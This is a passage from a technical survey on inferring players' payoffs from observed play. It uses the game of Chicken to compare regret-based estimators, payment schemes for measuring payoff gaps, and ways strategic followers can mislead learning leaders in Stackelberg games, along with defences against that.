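where a_i′ is an alternative action for player i and a_−i is what the others did. The analyst averages this over the observations and looks for the payoffs that make it smallest. The loss is zero exactly when every observation is a Nash equilibrium. If payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, it is convex, because it adds up maxima of linear functions. It is also cheap to compute, since the analyst only has to find each player's best reply to what the others actually did and never has to solve for an equilibrium.

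An agent shouldn't apply this formula round by round to players who follow a mediator. When the outcome is (C, C), player 2 could have gained x by daring, so the loss is x. The other two outcomes under P add nothing if both gaps are positive. Player 2's average loss is then x/3, so the estimate is x = 0. This is wrong because player 2 didn't know what player 1 was about to do. The agent can correct the error by averaging the gain from "dare whenever told to give way" over all the relevant rounds before checking whether it is positive. The loss then becomes the regret used earlier, which is zero for every vector in the wedge. The agent can use it to measure how badly payoffs fit, but not to choose among those that fit perfectly.

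A scale convention is harmless if some payoffs fit the data exactly, but otherwise it can affect the estimated ratio of the gaps as well as their scale. In the earlier example, a player obeyed (3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0) in one month and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) in the next, which no positive gaps x and y can explain. For positive gaps, the first month's regret is (3x − y)/5 when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the second month's is |x − y|/4. If y is fixed at 1, total regret is smallest at x = 1/3. If x is fixed at 1 instead, total regret is smallest at y = 1, so the estimate of x/y changes from 1/3 to 1.

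#### Fit, prediction and noise

Ideally, the analyst would minimise the prediction error, which is the squared distance between observed behaviour and the nearest equilibrium under the estimated payoffs. This is usually too hard, because the computer has to solve for an equilibrium at every candidate. Feik and colleagues prove that under certain conditions

(μ − L/2) × prediction error ≤ suboptimality loss.

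Here L limits how sharply each player's payoff curves as its own action changes, and μ measures how strongly the players' combined incentives push them back towards equilibrium. If μ is greater than L/2, a small loss guarantees a small prediction error.

Their simulations had 20 firms choosing how much to sell in seven markets, and compared the new loss with an older one that uses only the slope of each payoff function at the observed action. Without noise, both predicted new equilibria almost perfectly. When the noise exceeded about 5 per cent of the observed quantities, the older method's errors rose sharply, and additional noisy data increased them further. The older method could make noisy observations look consistent by flattening the payoffs until firms had little reason to choose one action over another. The new loss compares each observed action with the best reply, which may be far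 away, and its errors grew much more slowly.

This advantage doesn't carry over to Chicken, because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probability of daring, and Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are identical for linear payoffs. The condition on μ also fails in Chicken, so a small loss doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Feik and colleagues add that the parameters can be wrong even when prediction is perfect and there is no noise.

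#### Fitting as a contest

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, minimise the same sum of possible gains, but treat the problem as a contest in which one side chooses payoffs to make the observed behaviour look rational and the other looks for profitable deviations from it. Both sides adjust their choices in small steps. If each player's possible gains are convex in the parameters and the payoffs are smooth enough, the number of steps needed to bring the gains below ε grows like 1/ε². A slower version works when the analyst can only estimate payoffs by simulating the game.

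The method is guaranteed only to find payoffs that fit, so it can stop at any that do, and the starting point affects which ones. Suppose the side choosing deviations always finds the best one. If the search starts at x = 2 and y = 1, player 2's regret under P is (x − y)/3, so each step lowers x and raises y by the same amount until both are 1.5, which gives an estimated ratio of 1. If it starts at x = 1 and y = 5, the regret is already zero, so the search stays there and the estimated ratio is 0.2.

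Goktas and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated games of each type. In one type, buyers with fixed budgets shared a supply of goods they regarded as substitutes. When only the budgets were unknown, the method recovered them every time. When the buyers' tastes were also unknown, it recovered the true parameters in only 12 per cent of games, even though the total that players could gain by deviating averaged just 0.012. In a second type, where buyers spend a constant share of their budget on each good, it recovered budgets and tastes in 99.6 per cent of games. This second type has a unique equilibrium, and recovery was most reliable in games with that property. Goktas and colleagues also fitted a model of the Spanish electricity market, whose true parameters are unknown. The model's price forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method.

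Estimated payoffs that fit one group of players can fail badly with another, as Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In Chicken, for example, suppose player 1 always gives way and player 2 always dares. The agent could explain this by giving player 2 a payoff of 1 for daring and 0 for giving way, whatever player 1 does. If a driver who always dares then replaced player 1, a player 2 with these payoffs would crash every time, but the real player 2 would give way.

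### Predicting behaviour without choosing payoffs

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to choose one estimate. Waugh and colleagues introduced a method that avoids this choice in 2011 and extended it in the 2013 version of their paper. They assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights w. Instead of estimating w, they look for a predicted distribution that is at least as stable as the observed one for any w.

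Let σ be the observed distribution and σ̂ the prediction. For every weight vector w in the class considered, the largest regret under σ̂ must not exceed the largest regret under σ. If this condition holds, the players' true weights are in the class, and σ is a correlated equilibrium, then σ̂ is one too.

There are infinitely many possible w, but Waugh and colleagues found an equivalent finite condition. For a rule f such as "whenever told to give way, dare", let r_f(σ) list how much each feature would change on average if a player followed f. When w can be any vector, the condition is

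r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_f(g) · r_g(σ) for every rule f,

where the weights η_f(g) are non-negative and sum to one for each f. To see why this is enough, multiply both sides by w. Each predicted regret is then a weighted average of the observed regrets, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The constraints are linear in σ̂ and η, and the distributions that meet them form what Waugh and colleagues call the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

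When many predicted distributions of play meet the constraints, one rule is to choose the one with the highest entropy. Kuleshov and Schrijvers's rule instead maximises the entropy of the payoffs. If the true behaviour also meets the constraints, the highest-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log loss of all the predictions that meet them. Log loss is a score that penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what actually happens.

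#### The method in Chicken

How well this works depends on the class of payoffs, and not in the way one might expect. Suppose the observer has seen P and allows each driver to have any payoffs at all:

- A player 2 with x = 0 and y = 1 has no regret under P but would regret any crash, so the prediction can't include crashes.
- A player 2 with x = −1 and y = 0 has a regret of 1/3 under P, so (C, D) can't have a probability above 1/3. The same argument for player 1 limits (D, C) to 1/3.
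- A player 2 with x = y = 1 has no regret under P, so (C, C) can't be more likely than (D, C).

The only distribution left is P. The observer predicts the drivers' behaviour perfectly and has learnt nothing about which payoffs they have.

Suppose the observer knows both players' true payoffs up to a common scale. Only those payoffs then matter, and the uniform distribution over the four joint actions is also an equilibrium for them. This distribution has the highest entropy, so the method chooses it and predicts a crash in a quarter of rounds, although crashes never happen under P. The observer knows more about the payoffs but makes a worse prediction, because the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the drivers follow.

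Waugh and colleagues acknowledge in the 2013 version that their condition treats all equilibria alike, so it can't capture a preference for a large total payoff. They suggest also requiring each player's expected payoff to be the same under the prediction as under the observed behaviour, for every w. In the example, this recovers P, since no other equilibrium has the same total payoff.

The calculation produces a payoff vector θ_f for each rule f as a by-product. The predicted probability of a joint action is proportional to the exponential of minus the total regret that these vectors assign to it. In 2011, Waugh and colleagues suggested averaging these vectors to get a single estimate of w, but they proved nothing about how close the average is to the true weights. The 2011 abstract listed recovering a reward function as one of the aims, while the 2013 abstract mentions only behaviour.

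#### Drivers and hotels

Waugh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated road network. Seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, so there were 16,384 joint actions. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and a little about fuel, and they followed an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen for its large total payoff. The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. Counting how often each joint action occurred was more accurate only after about 10,000 observations. Counting was bound to become more accurate eventually because the method's assumptions left out the drivers' preference for a large total payoff.

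They then changed the game and predicted behaviour in the new version without observing it. They compared the predictions' scores, where lower is better, with those of logistic regression, which used the same features but ignored regret.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Inverse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
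| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Waugh and colleagues say that the true behaviour would score about 2.7 and a uniform guess about 6.8. But a uniform guess over 16,384 joint actions should score 14 in bits or 9.7 in natural units, so the scale of the scores is unclear. The method still did better in all four games.

The 2013 version adds real data on six mid-priced hotel chains in 40 Texas counties. Every quarter for 15 years, each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, so there were 729 possible joint actions. No chain did anything in more than 80 per cent of the 2,205 observations. Inverse correlated equilibrium reduced log loss by 6.3 per cent compared with a model that used only the frequencies of the joint actions. The reduction was 4.3 per cent for a method that treated each chain as a lone decision-maker and 2.6 per cent for logistic regression.

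The three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act. They differed only in how well they predicted which chain, where a chain's rivals should matter. The improvement is small, and the model treated chains in the same county as interchangeable, which Waugh and colleagues admit is wrong. Since nobody knows the chains' true payoffs, the test can't show whether the method learnt anything about them.

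#### A different method with the same name

The linear program of Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, described earlier, and the method of Waugh and colleagues are both called inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE). The linear program takes the observed distribution as fixed and solves for a set of payoffs, whereas Waugh and colleagues solve for a predicted distribution. A good forecast from their method is therefore no evidence that the linear program recovers payoffs accurately.

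### A comparison on Chicken and simulated traffic

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared three estimators in January 2026. One was the linear program of Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, which they call ICE.

The second was a maximum-likelihood estimator that assumes play follows a correlated equilibrium. It represents the equilibrium as a mixture of the five corners of the equilibrium set, whose positions depend on the payoffs. It then searches for the payoffs and mixture that make the observed joint actions most likely.

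The third assumed that each player responds to the other's last action with logit errors, and fitted the long-run frequencies of this process.

In the game of Chicken, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. The table shows the mean absolute error over the four weights.

| Estimator | 500 samples | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
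| Maximum likelihood, correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Logit dynamics | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight, without using the data, would give an error of 0.15. The linear program did little better than this guess, and more data barely helped. The maximum-likelihood estimator's error was a little over half that of the guess.

However, the estimator's error may not keep falling towards zero. If the observed frequencies are a correlated equilibrium for some payoffs, a mixture of the corners for those payoffs reproduces the frequencies exactly. No other distribution makes the data more likely, so all such payoffs tie. If the frequencies match P exactly, every ratio x/y above 0 and up to 1 has the same likelihood, so the estimator still needs a rule for choosing among them.

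The logit estimator's error of 0.433 is much larger than the error from guessing. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues connect it to the precision parameters λ, which rose from 0.5 to 2 at 1,000 samples and made the estimates more sensitive to noise. Part of the error may also be one of scale, because the logit formula can't separate λ from the size of the payoffs and the optimisation problem as written doesn't fix the size of the weights.

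#### Drivers at a crossing

The other three tests used the traffic simulator SUMO to model two drivers approaching a crossing without traffic lights. Each driver could wait or go. Payoffs depended on eight weighted features, including how soon the driver would reach the crossing and how close the two cars would come to colliding.

One test again drew the joint actions from a correlated equilibrium. The maximum-likelihood estimator's average error was 0.019 with 500 samples and 0.017 with 2,000. The logit estimator's errors were 0.041 and 0.043, and the linear program's was 0.111 at every sample size. These errors are smaller than those for Chicken mainly because most of the true weights were close to zero. Setting all the weights to zero would give an error of 0.125, only slightly worse than the linear program's. Putting all the weight on the most important feature would give 0.02, so the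 maximum-likelihood estimator recovered little beyond that feature.

In another test, a signal privately recommended an action to each driver, and both obeyed. From 500 observations, the maximum-likelihood estimator predicted 86.4 per cent of the actions correctly and the linear program 41.8 per cent. If the score counts each driver's action separately, the linear program did worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

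The data in the Chicken test and these two traffic tests all came from a correlated equilibrium. This favours methods that assume one, especially the maximum-likelihood estimator, because it models the equilibrium directly. The logit estimator was at a disadvantage because its model makes the players' actions independent in the long run, so no payoffs would let it reproduce a distribution like P.

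In the final test, the drivers had no signal and their behaviour varied at random. The logit estimator's 72.6 per cent accuracy, mentioned earlier, comes from this test. Accuracy was the same whether Aguirre Salazar and colleagues fixed both precisions at 1 or estimated them, although the estimated values, 1 and 3, matched the frequencies of the joint actions better. They gave no accuracy for the other two methods because, they said, the equilibrium assumption no longer held. But their appendix lists a maximum-likelihood fit for these data, with all the weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the drivers choose independently. The maximum-likelihood estimator can therefore describe uncoordinated drivers too, and reporting its accuracy would have shown how much it loses when the drivers may not be in equilibrium.

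## Changing the game to learn more, and opponents who mislead

All three estimators in that comparison were limited to data on what the drivers happened to do. An agent that can change the game, or watch someone else change it, can learn much more. Each new game in which player 2's underlying payoffs stay the same adds obedience inequalities, which may rule out payoffs that fit the earlier games.

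Money is a convenient way to change a game by a known amount. Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are in dollars, player 2 wants the largest average winnings, and the mediator keeps recommending P. A third party, usually called the principal, pays player 2 a bonus s whenever it gives way. Player 2 then gains x − s instead of x by daring when player 1 gives way, and y + s instead of y by giving way when player 1 dares. Player 2 therefore obeys P only if y + s ≥ x − s ≥ 0. If the bonus is instead t for daring, the two gains become x + t and y − t. The table shows how a player 2 with the true payoffs responds if player 1 keeps obeying.

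| Bonus for player 2 | What player 2 does | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Obeys P | y ≥ x ≥ 0 |
| 1/24 for giving way | Obeys P | x ≥ 1/24 |
| 1/8 for giving way | Gives way when told to dare | x ≤ 1/8 |
| 1/100 for daring | Dares when told to give way | y ≤ x + 1/50 |

Together, these responses show that x is between 1/24 and 1/8 and x/y is between 0.68 and 1. Obedience to P alone showed only that x/y was between 0 and 1, and gave no information about the size of the gaps.

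Some changes add nothing. Obedience to a coin toss between the two pure equilibria, for example, already follows from obedience to P.

### What a bonus measures

The measurement is cleanest when player 2 is certain of player 1's move. Suppose player 2 knows that player 1 always gives way. With a bonus s for giving way, player 2 gets 5/12 + s from giving way and 6/12 from daring, so it stops daring when s reaches 1/12, which equals x. In general, a + s reaches b when s = b − a, so the bonus at which player 2 switches is the payoff gap in dollars.

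Measuring y requires player 1 to always dare while the principal offers a bonus for daring. Player 2 starts to accept crashes when that bonus reaches c − d, which is also 1/12. The agent then knows both gaps without choosing a normalisation or assuming anything about how the mediator picks an equilibrium.

If player 2 responds to each offer at once, the principal can find x by repeatedly halving the range. Starting from a range of 0 to 1, it offers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and player 2 gives way each time. At 1/16 player 2 dares, so x lies between 1/16 and 1/8. Three more offers narrow the range to less than 0.01. If each player had ten actions, player 2 would have 90 gaps, and finding them all to the same precision would take about 630 offers.

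Even then, the agent would not know whether player 2 wants player 1 to give way, because each bonus affects only player 2's choice between its own actions.

### Paying players who learn from experience

The halving method fails with players who respond to their whole history. Suppose player 2 picks whichever action would have earned more in total over all past rounds. Player 1 always gives way, and the principal pays player 2 an extra 1/2 for giving way in each of the first 1,000 rounds. Giving way then earns player 2 5/12 more per round than daring, for a total lead of about 417. When the payments stop, daring catches up by only 1/12 a round, so player 2 keeps giving way for another 5,000 rounds. A principal that watched only the first few thousand of those rounds would conclude that player 2 had nothing to gain by daring. Smoothed versions of this rule are standard methods for keeping regret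 low, so the problem is common.

Zhang and colleagues designed their payment scheme for such players, assuming only that each player's regret over T rounds is at most K√T for some constant K. The principal sees how everyone plays, chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, and can send each player a private signal. Before acting, each player sees their signal but not the payments.

With one player to study, the principal treats the task as a contest. It starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the player has been using and raises the others, keeping the sum of the payments fixed. The player tries to maximize the total of payoff and payment, while the principal's adjustments push that total down. The contest is balanced only when every action gives the player the same total. In Chicken, with player 1 always giving way, this happens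 when the principal pays player 2 25/24 for giving way and 23/24 for daring, since both actions then bring a total of 35/24. The payments differ by 1/12, which is again x.

The principal can make these adjustments without knowing player 2's payoffs, because it only needs to observe player 2's actions. When both sides of a zero-sum contest have low regret, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, so the principal can estimate the gap from its average payments.

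With several players, the principal studies one at a time and holds the others' actions fixed. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them 2 for taking it. Since payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1, they do best to comply whatever anyone else does. The players must have low regret for each signal separately. Otherwise a player that had done unusually well in earlier rounds could play badly for a long time and still have low regret overall, and the principal would learn nothing from its choices.

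To learn all the gaps to within ε, the principal needs a number of rounds that grows like 1/ε² times a polynomial in K and the number of joint actions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed in fewer than K²/(4ε²) rounds, which is 2,500 rounds when K = 1 and ε = 0.01. The scheme pays about $1 a round to the driver it is studying and $2 to the other, so 2,500 rounds would cost about $7,500. Over the same rounds, the two drivers together could earn at most about $2,083 from the game itself. Such spending makes sense if the principal will use the results for a long time, for example to steer the players towards an equilibrium it prefers, which is the application Zhang and colleagues intend.

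#### Halving the range again

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, repair the halving method. Their principal, which they call a mediator, sees only the joint action that occurs in each round. It gives the players a label, or context, and they learn separately in each context. The mediator uses a new context for every test, so old payments don't affect the player's response to new ones.

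The principal keeps a range that must contain the gap and tests two bonuses for many rounds each, one a quarter of the way up the range and the other three quarters. If player 2 gives way in at least three quarters of the rounds for a bonus, the gap can exceed that bonus only slightly. If player 2 gives way in at most a quarter of them, the gap can fall below that bonus only slightly, and any share in between is inconclusive.

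Suppose K = 1 and player 1 always gives way. The principal first tests bonuses of 1/4 and 3/4, for 256 rounds each. Player 2 gives way in both tests, which narrows x to between 0 and 1/3 after allowing for error. The next two bonuses are 1/12 and 1/4. The smaller one happens to equal x, so player 2 is indifferent and the test may well be inconclusive, but the test of the larger one still gives a clear result. The method needs two bonuses, half a range apart, so that x can't be close to both.

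The tests become much longer as the range narrows. To guarantee a range of 0.01, the principal may have to repeat a single bonus up to 2.56 million times, whereas seven offers would be enough if the player responded at once. In games with several players, the required number of rounds is proportional to the number of joint actions, while in Zhang and colleagues' proof it grows with the cube of that number.

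Yorulmaz and Başar extend the method to games with several moves in sequence, such as poker. The principal needs more rounds in these games if some situations are hard to reach. The principal can also steer the players while learning about them, with average payments that shrink towards zero. In the single-move games covered by both papers, the principal still cannot learn the amounts w(i).

### Acting as if the payoffs were different

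The 2,500-round minimum comes from an argument about imitation. A player allowed some regret can act as if its payoffs were slightly different, and nobody can tell it apart from a player who really has those payoffs. Assuming low regret limits how far the imitated payoffs can differ from the real ones. But a player who knows that someone is studying it and will use the results may accept a lot of regret now for a better outcome later.

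Researchers have studied this mostly in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and a follower sees it and responds. The leader tries various strategies, infers the follower's payoffs from the responses, and then commits to the best strategy given those payoffs.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker on target A and 1 on target B. The defender loses 1 in either case, and a failed attack gives both sides 0. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is then 3/4 and the defender's is −1/4. If the attacker behaves as though A were also worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker's expected payoff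 from attacking A is then 3/2, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2.

The attacker's lie leads the defender to play her maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff against any opponent. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, it is always optimal for the attacker to make her do this. She could have worked out that strategy from her own payoffs, so she gains nothing by studying the attacker.

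In other games, the follower may prefer to give the leader more than this minimum. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can bring about an outcome by imitating other payoffs if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower can't push the leader below that payoff, because the leader can always switch to its maximin strategy. To bring about an outcome that meets this condition, the follower has to make every other commitment look unattractive by seeming ready to respond to it in a way that hurts the leader. Some patterns of threats aren't consistent with any single payoff vector, so most of the proof consists of constructing payoffs that support suitable threats.

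The follower can find its best lie quickly by solving one linear program for each of its own actions and picking the best result. Each program maximises the follower's true payoff subject to the leader getting at least the maximin payoff. If the fake payoffs leave the leader with several equally good commitments, the follower can usually adjust those payoffs so that only one remains, while losing an arbitrarily small amount of its true payoff.

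#### A lie in Chicken

Suppose player 1 is the leader and commits to giving way with probability q. An honest player 2 gives way if q is at most 1/2. Player 1 learns this and commits to always daring, which is its best option because player 2 then gives way.

Now suppose player 2 behaves as though its payoffs were (5, 6, 0, 1)/12, so that it would rather crash than give way to a driver who dares. It dares in every test. Player 1 concludes that daring won't make player 2 give way, and commits to always giving way itself.

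| How player 2 behaves | What player 1 commits to | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | Always daring | 6/12 | 1/12 |
| As if it had (5, 6, 0, 1)/12 | Always giving way | 1/12 | 6/12 |

The lie multiplies player 2's payoff by six and leaves player 1 with 1/12, its maximin payoff. Once player 1 gives way every time, player 2 loses no payoff by keeping up the lie. Daring is then the best response for both the real player 2 and the one it is imitating, so player 1 never sees anything suspicious.

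A follower generally needs to know the leader's payoffs to choose the best lie. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower with this knowledge can also mislead a leader that learns only which of its actions earn the most, without estimating anyone's payoffs. An agent that keeps its payoffs private is therefore harder to exploit, though not in Chicken, where player 2 only needs to know that player 1 would rather give way than crash.

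Deception can even help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A follower that pretends it would answer cooperation with cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate, and both are better off as long as the follower keeps acting that way.

### When both players helped to shape the recommendations

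The agent in the running example infers player 2's payoffs from P, but P depends on what the mediator believed about those payoffs. If the players told the mediator their payoffs, or trained software that bargained over the distribution, player 2 could have influenced P before the agent saw it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, find that people whose learning software plays a game for them generally have an incentive to give that software false information about what they want. Tsai and Han's networks could have this problem, because each one scores its proposals using payoffs that its owner supplies.

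Suppose the mediator asks both players for their payoffs and recommends the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Player 1 is honest, but player 2 exaggerates how bad a crash would be for it and reports (5, 6, 1, −1)/12. This doubles the reported y to 2/12 and leaves x at 1/12. The mediator now believes it can recommend (C, C) twice as often as (D, C) without tempting player 2 to dare, and its best distribution becomes (2/5, 2/5, 1/5, 0).

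Player 2's true expected payoff rises from 4/12 under P to 4.6/12, while player 1's falls from 4/12 to 3.6/12. In any one round, player 2 would do better still by daring when told to give way, since its expected payoff is 12/36 from daring and 11/36 from obeying. But the mediator would notice the disobedience because it knows what it recommended.

Suppose the mediator would go back to P for good after one act of disobedience. By disobeying, player 2 would gain 1/36 now but lose 0.6/12 in every later round. If δ is the value player 2 places on a payoff one round from now, relative to the same payoff today, player 2 keeps obeying whenever δ is at least 5/14, or about 0.36.

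An agent that saw this obedience would apply the usual inequality and conclude that x/y is at most 1/2, when the true ratio is 1. The agent wrongly treats each round as a separate game, and more data would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Defences

Gan and colleagues' defender can protect herself by departing slightly from the strategy that looks best. When she learns that she should guard each target half the time, she guards B only 49 per cent of the time. An attacker who valued the two targets equally would then attack B, so an attacker pretending to do so must also attack B or reveal the lie. It gets about 1/2 from attacking B, less than the 3/4 it would have got by being honest.

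*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a general method. The leader announces in advance what it will do for each set of payoffs the follower might appear to have. In the paper's example, a ranger protects two areas from a poacher, who is equally likely to be one of two types. If the ranger believes whatever the poacher's behaviour suggests, the type that values area 1 more imitates the other, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1 and leaves the ranger with an average of 0. The ranger can prevent this by adjusting her patrols very slightly, so that the imitated type prefers to attack area 2. An imitator would then have to attack area 2 as well, for an expected payoff of −1/3. The adjustment lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005 when she meets the type that prefers area 2, but raises her average to 0.2475.

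A policy that gives the follower no reason to lie always exists, since the leader can ignore what it learns and do the same thing every time. Finding the best policy is much harder, and with many possible types, even approximating it is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable if the leader can randomise over complete outcomes and considers only policies that make honesty optimal.

In Chicken, player 1 could announce that if player 2 behaves like someone who always dares, it will give way only one time in six. A liar would then have to keep daring for an expected payoff of (1/6)(6/12) = 1/12, the same as it would get by being honest. Against a driver who really does always dare, player 1 gets 1/72 with this policy instead of 1/12. But it gets 6/12 against everyone who would otherwise have lied. Player 1 does better with the policy than by believing what it sees unless more than six in seven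 of its opponents really do always dare.

But player 1's threat must be credible. Once player 1 is convinced that player 2 will always dare, player 1 would rather give way than crash five times out of six, and a player 2 who expects player 1 to back down will still lie.

If there are many players, a mediator can also ask them for their payoffs and then suggest actions, as in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015). If the mediator computes its suggestions in a way that hardly depends on any one player's report, nobody can gain much by lying, and reporting honestly and then following the suggestions becomes close to an equilibrium as the number of players grows. This approach doesn't help with two players, because each supplies half of the information.

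### When the cost of lying is enough to deter it

Player 2 might be deterred from lying because it has to crash to convince player 1 that it always dares, and each crash earns it 1/12 less than giving way. Gan and colleagues' security model leaves out such losses on the grounds that the learning period is short compared with what follows. This is reasonable for Chicken if player 2 is patient. A successful lie earns player 2 an extra 5/12 a round, so even if it takes 100 crashes to convince player 1, player 2 recovers its losses within the next 20 rounds.

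This loss matters more if player 2 is impatient and player 1 is slow to react. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a learner that waits D rounds before acting on anything it sees. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the follower will never give up more than δ^D/(1 − δ) in the current round, because it can't gain more than that by influencing later rounds.

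Suppose a single crash would convince player 1 for good, but only after D rounds. The lie lowers player 2's payoff by 1/12 now and adds (5/12) · δ^D/(1 − δ) in discounted later payoffs, so player 2 loses by lying if δ^D/(1 − δ) is below 1/5. When δ is 0.9, perhaps because the players have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, a delay of 38 rounds is enough to make the lie unprofitable. When δ is 0.99, player 1 has to wait 619 rounds. If player 2 cares about the future as much as the present and the game has no end, no delay is long enough.

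Waiting also causes losses, because player 1 keeps using a poor strategy in the meantime. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping observations into batches. In their security games, the extra loss from facing a forward-looking attacker is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Their learners also have to tolerate small lies, because a follower will still give up a little now for a later benefit.

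When player 1 measures gaps with payments, player 2 can distort the result by no more than it is willing to give up in a round. To make x look larger, player 2 has to turn down bonuses above x, and turning down a bonus of s costs it s − x. To make x look smaller, it has to accept bonuses below x, which costs it x − s. If it is never willing to give up more than 0.01 in a round, the bonus at which it switches from refusing to accepting is within 0.01 of x. With δ at 0.9, player 1 can ensure this accuracy by waiting 66 rounds before using the result.

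Whether a leader can profit from learning about a patient opponent depends on the game and on whether the leader can commit. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, start from a well-known result about a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer. If the buyer is patient and always values the product equally, no scheme for adjusting the price beats the best fixed price, because the buyer will refuse good offers to keep later prices low. They prove that pricing is unusual in this respect. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic and as patient as the leader.

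That result requires the leader to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Without commitment, economists expect a ratchet effect, in which a firm produces less than it could because high output this year would raise its target for next year. An agent that can't commit should therefore put more trust in what player 2 did before knowing it was being studied, or in dealings where player 2 had nothing to gain from being misjudged.

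## Error from limited data and what it costs

An agent can get an opponent's payoffs wrong even when the opponent is honest. The agent's log of past play may be too short, which more data would fix. More data won't help if one of the agent's assumptions is false or if the opponent's behaviour is consistent with many different payoffs.

| Source of error | Example in Chicken | Effect of more rounds |
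|---|---|---|
| Too few rounds | A log of 300 rounds implies that x/y is at most 0.92, when the true ratio is 1 | The estimated limit approaches 1 |
| A false assumption | The agent assumes a precision λ of 66 instead of 33 and halves both payoff gaps | The estimate settles on the wrong value |
| Ambiguity | Obedience to P fits every ratio x/y from 0 to 1 | None |

Four times as much data should roughly halve pure sampling error. It barely reduced the error of the linear program that Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested on the game of Chicken, so most of that error had another cause.

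Economists call payoffs partially identified when even perfect data leave them ambiguous. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. Some levels of profit allow more than one equilibrium, so the model predicts a set of outcomes instead of a single one, which makes the payoffs harder to infer.

### A log that excludes the truth

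Sampling error arises when nobody has announced P and the agent has to estimate it. Suppose 300 rounds of play under P produce 105 cases of (C, C), 98 of (C, D), 97 of (D, C) and no crashes. Player 2's inequality on hearing C becomes

97y ≥ 105x,

so x/y can be at most 0.92. The true payoffs have x = y, so the agent excludes them.

This log excludes the true payoffs because (C, C) occurred more often than (D, C), which happens in about 49 per cent of logs of this length. With more rounds, the estimated limit gets closer to 1, but it still falls on the wrong side about half the time because the two outcomes are equally likely under P.

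The true payoffs are easy to exclude because they lie on the edge of the feasible set. If the true ratio were 1/2, the log would exclude it only if (C, C) occurred more than twice as often as (D, C), which would happen in fewer than one log in 10,000.

The agent can repair this by allowing player 2 a little regret. Fixing y at 1 sets the scale. If x is also 1, the rule "dare whenever told to give way" gains player 2 one unit in each (C, C) round, loses it one unit in each (D, C) round and changes nothing otherwise. The average gain is zero under P, with a standard error of 0.047 over 300 rounds. In this log it is 8/300, or 0.027, well within the range of chance. A tolerance of 0.078, or 1.645 standard errors, would keep the true payoffs in 95 per cent of logs. It raises the limit on x/y in this log from 0.92 to 1.15.

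The other inequality, x ≥ 0, needs no tolerance. It follows from a log without crashes, and if the mediator did occasionally recommend a crash, obedience would imply a slightly higher lower bound on x, so x ≥ 0 would still hold.

The tolerance should shrink as the log grows, or the estimated set will stay too large. With 30,000 rounds, the same formula gives a tolerance of 0.008 and a limit of about 1.02. But a tolerance that always equals 1.645 standard errors will exclude the true payoffs in 5 per cent of logs, however long the logs are. For these errors to disappear in the long run, the tolerance has to shrink slightly more slowly than the standard error.

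The agent can also check the tolerance against its own payoffs. It knows that its two gaps are equal and that it obeyed every recommendation, yet its inequality on hearing C would require 98 to be at least 105. The log therefore excludes the agent's payoffs too, and any tolerance too small to readmit them is also too small for player 2.

#### Tolerances for larger games and for learners

Waugh and colleagues prove a cruder bound that covers all payoff vectors at once. Let K be the number of unknown weights in the payoffs and F the number of rules for deviating, such as "whenever told to give way, dare". If no rule changes any feature by more than one unit in a round, and the log contains at least

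(2/ε²) · log(2FK/δ)

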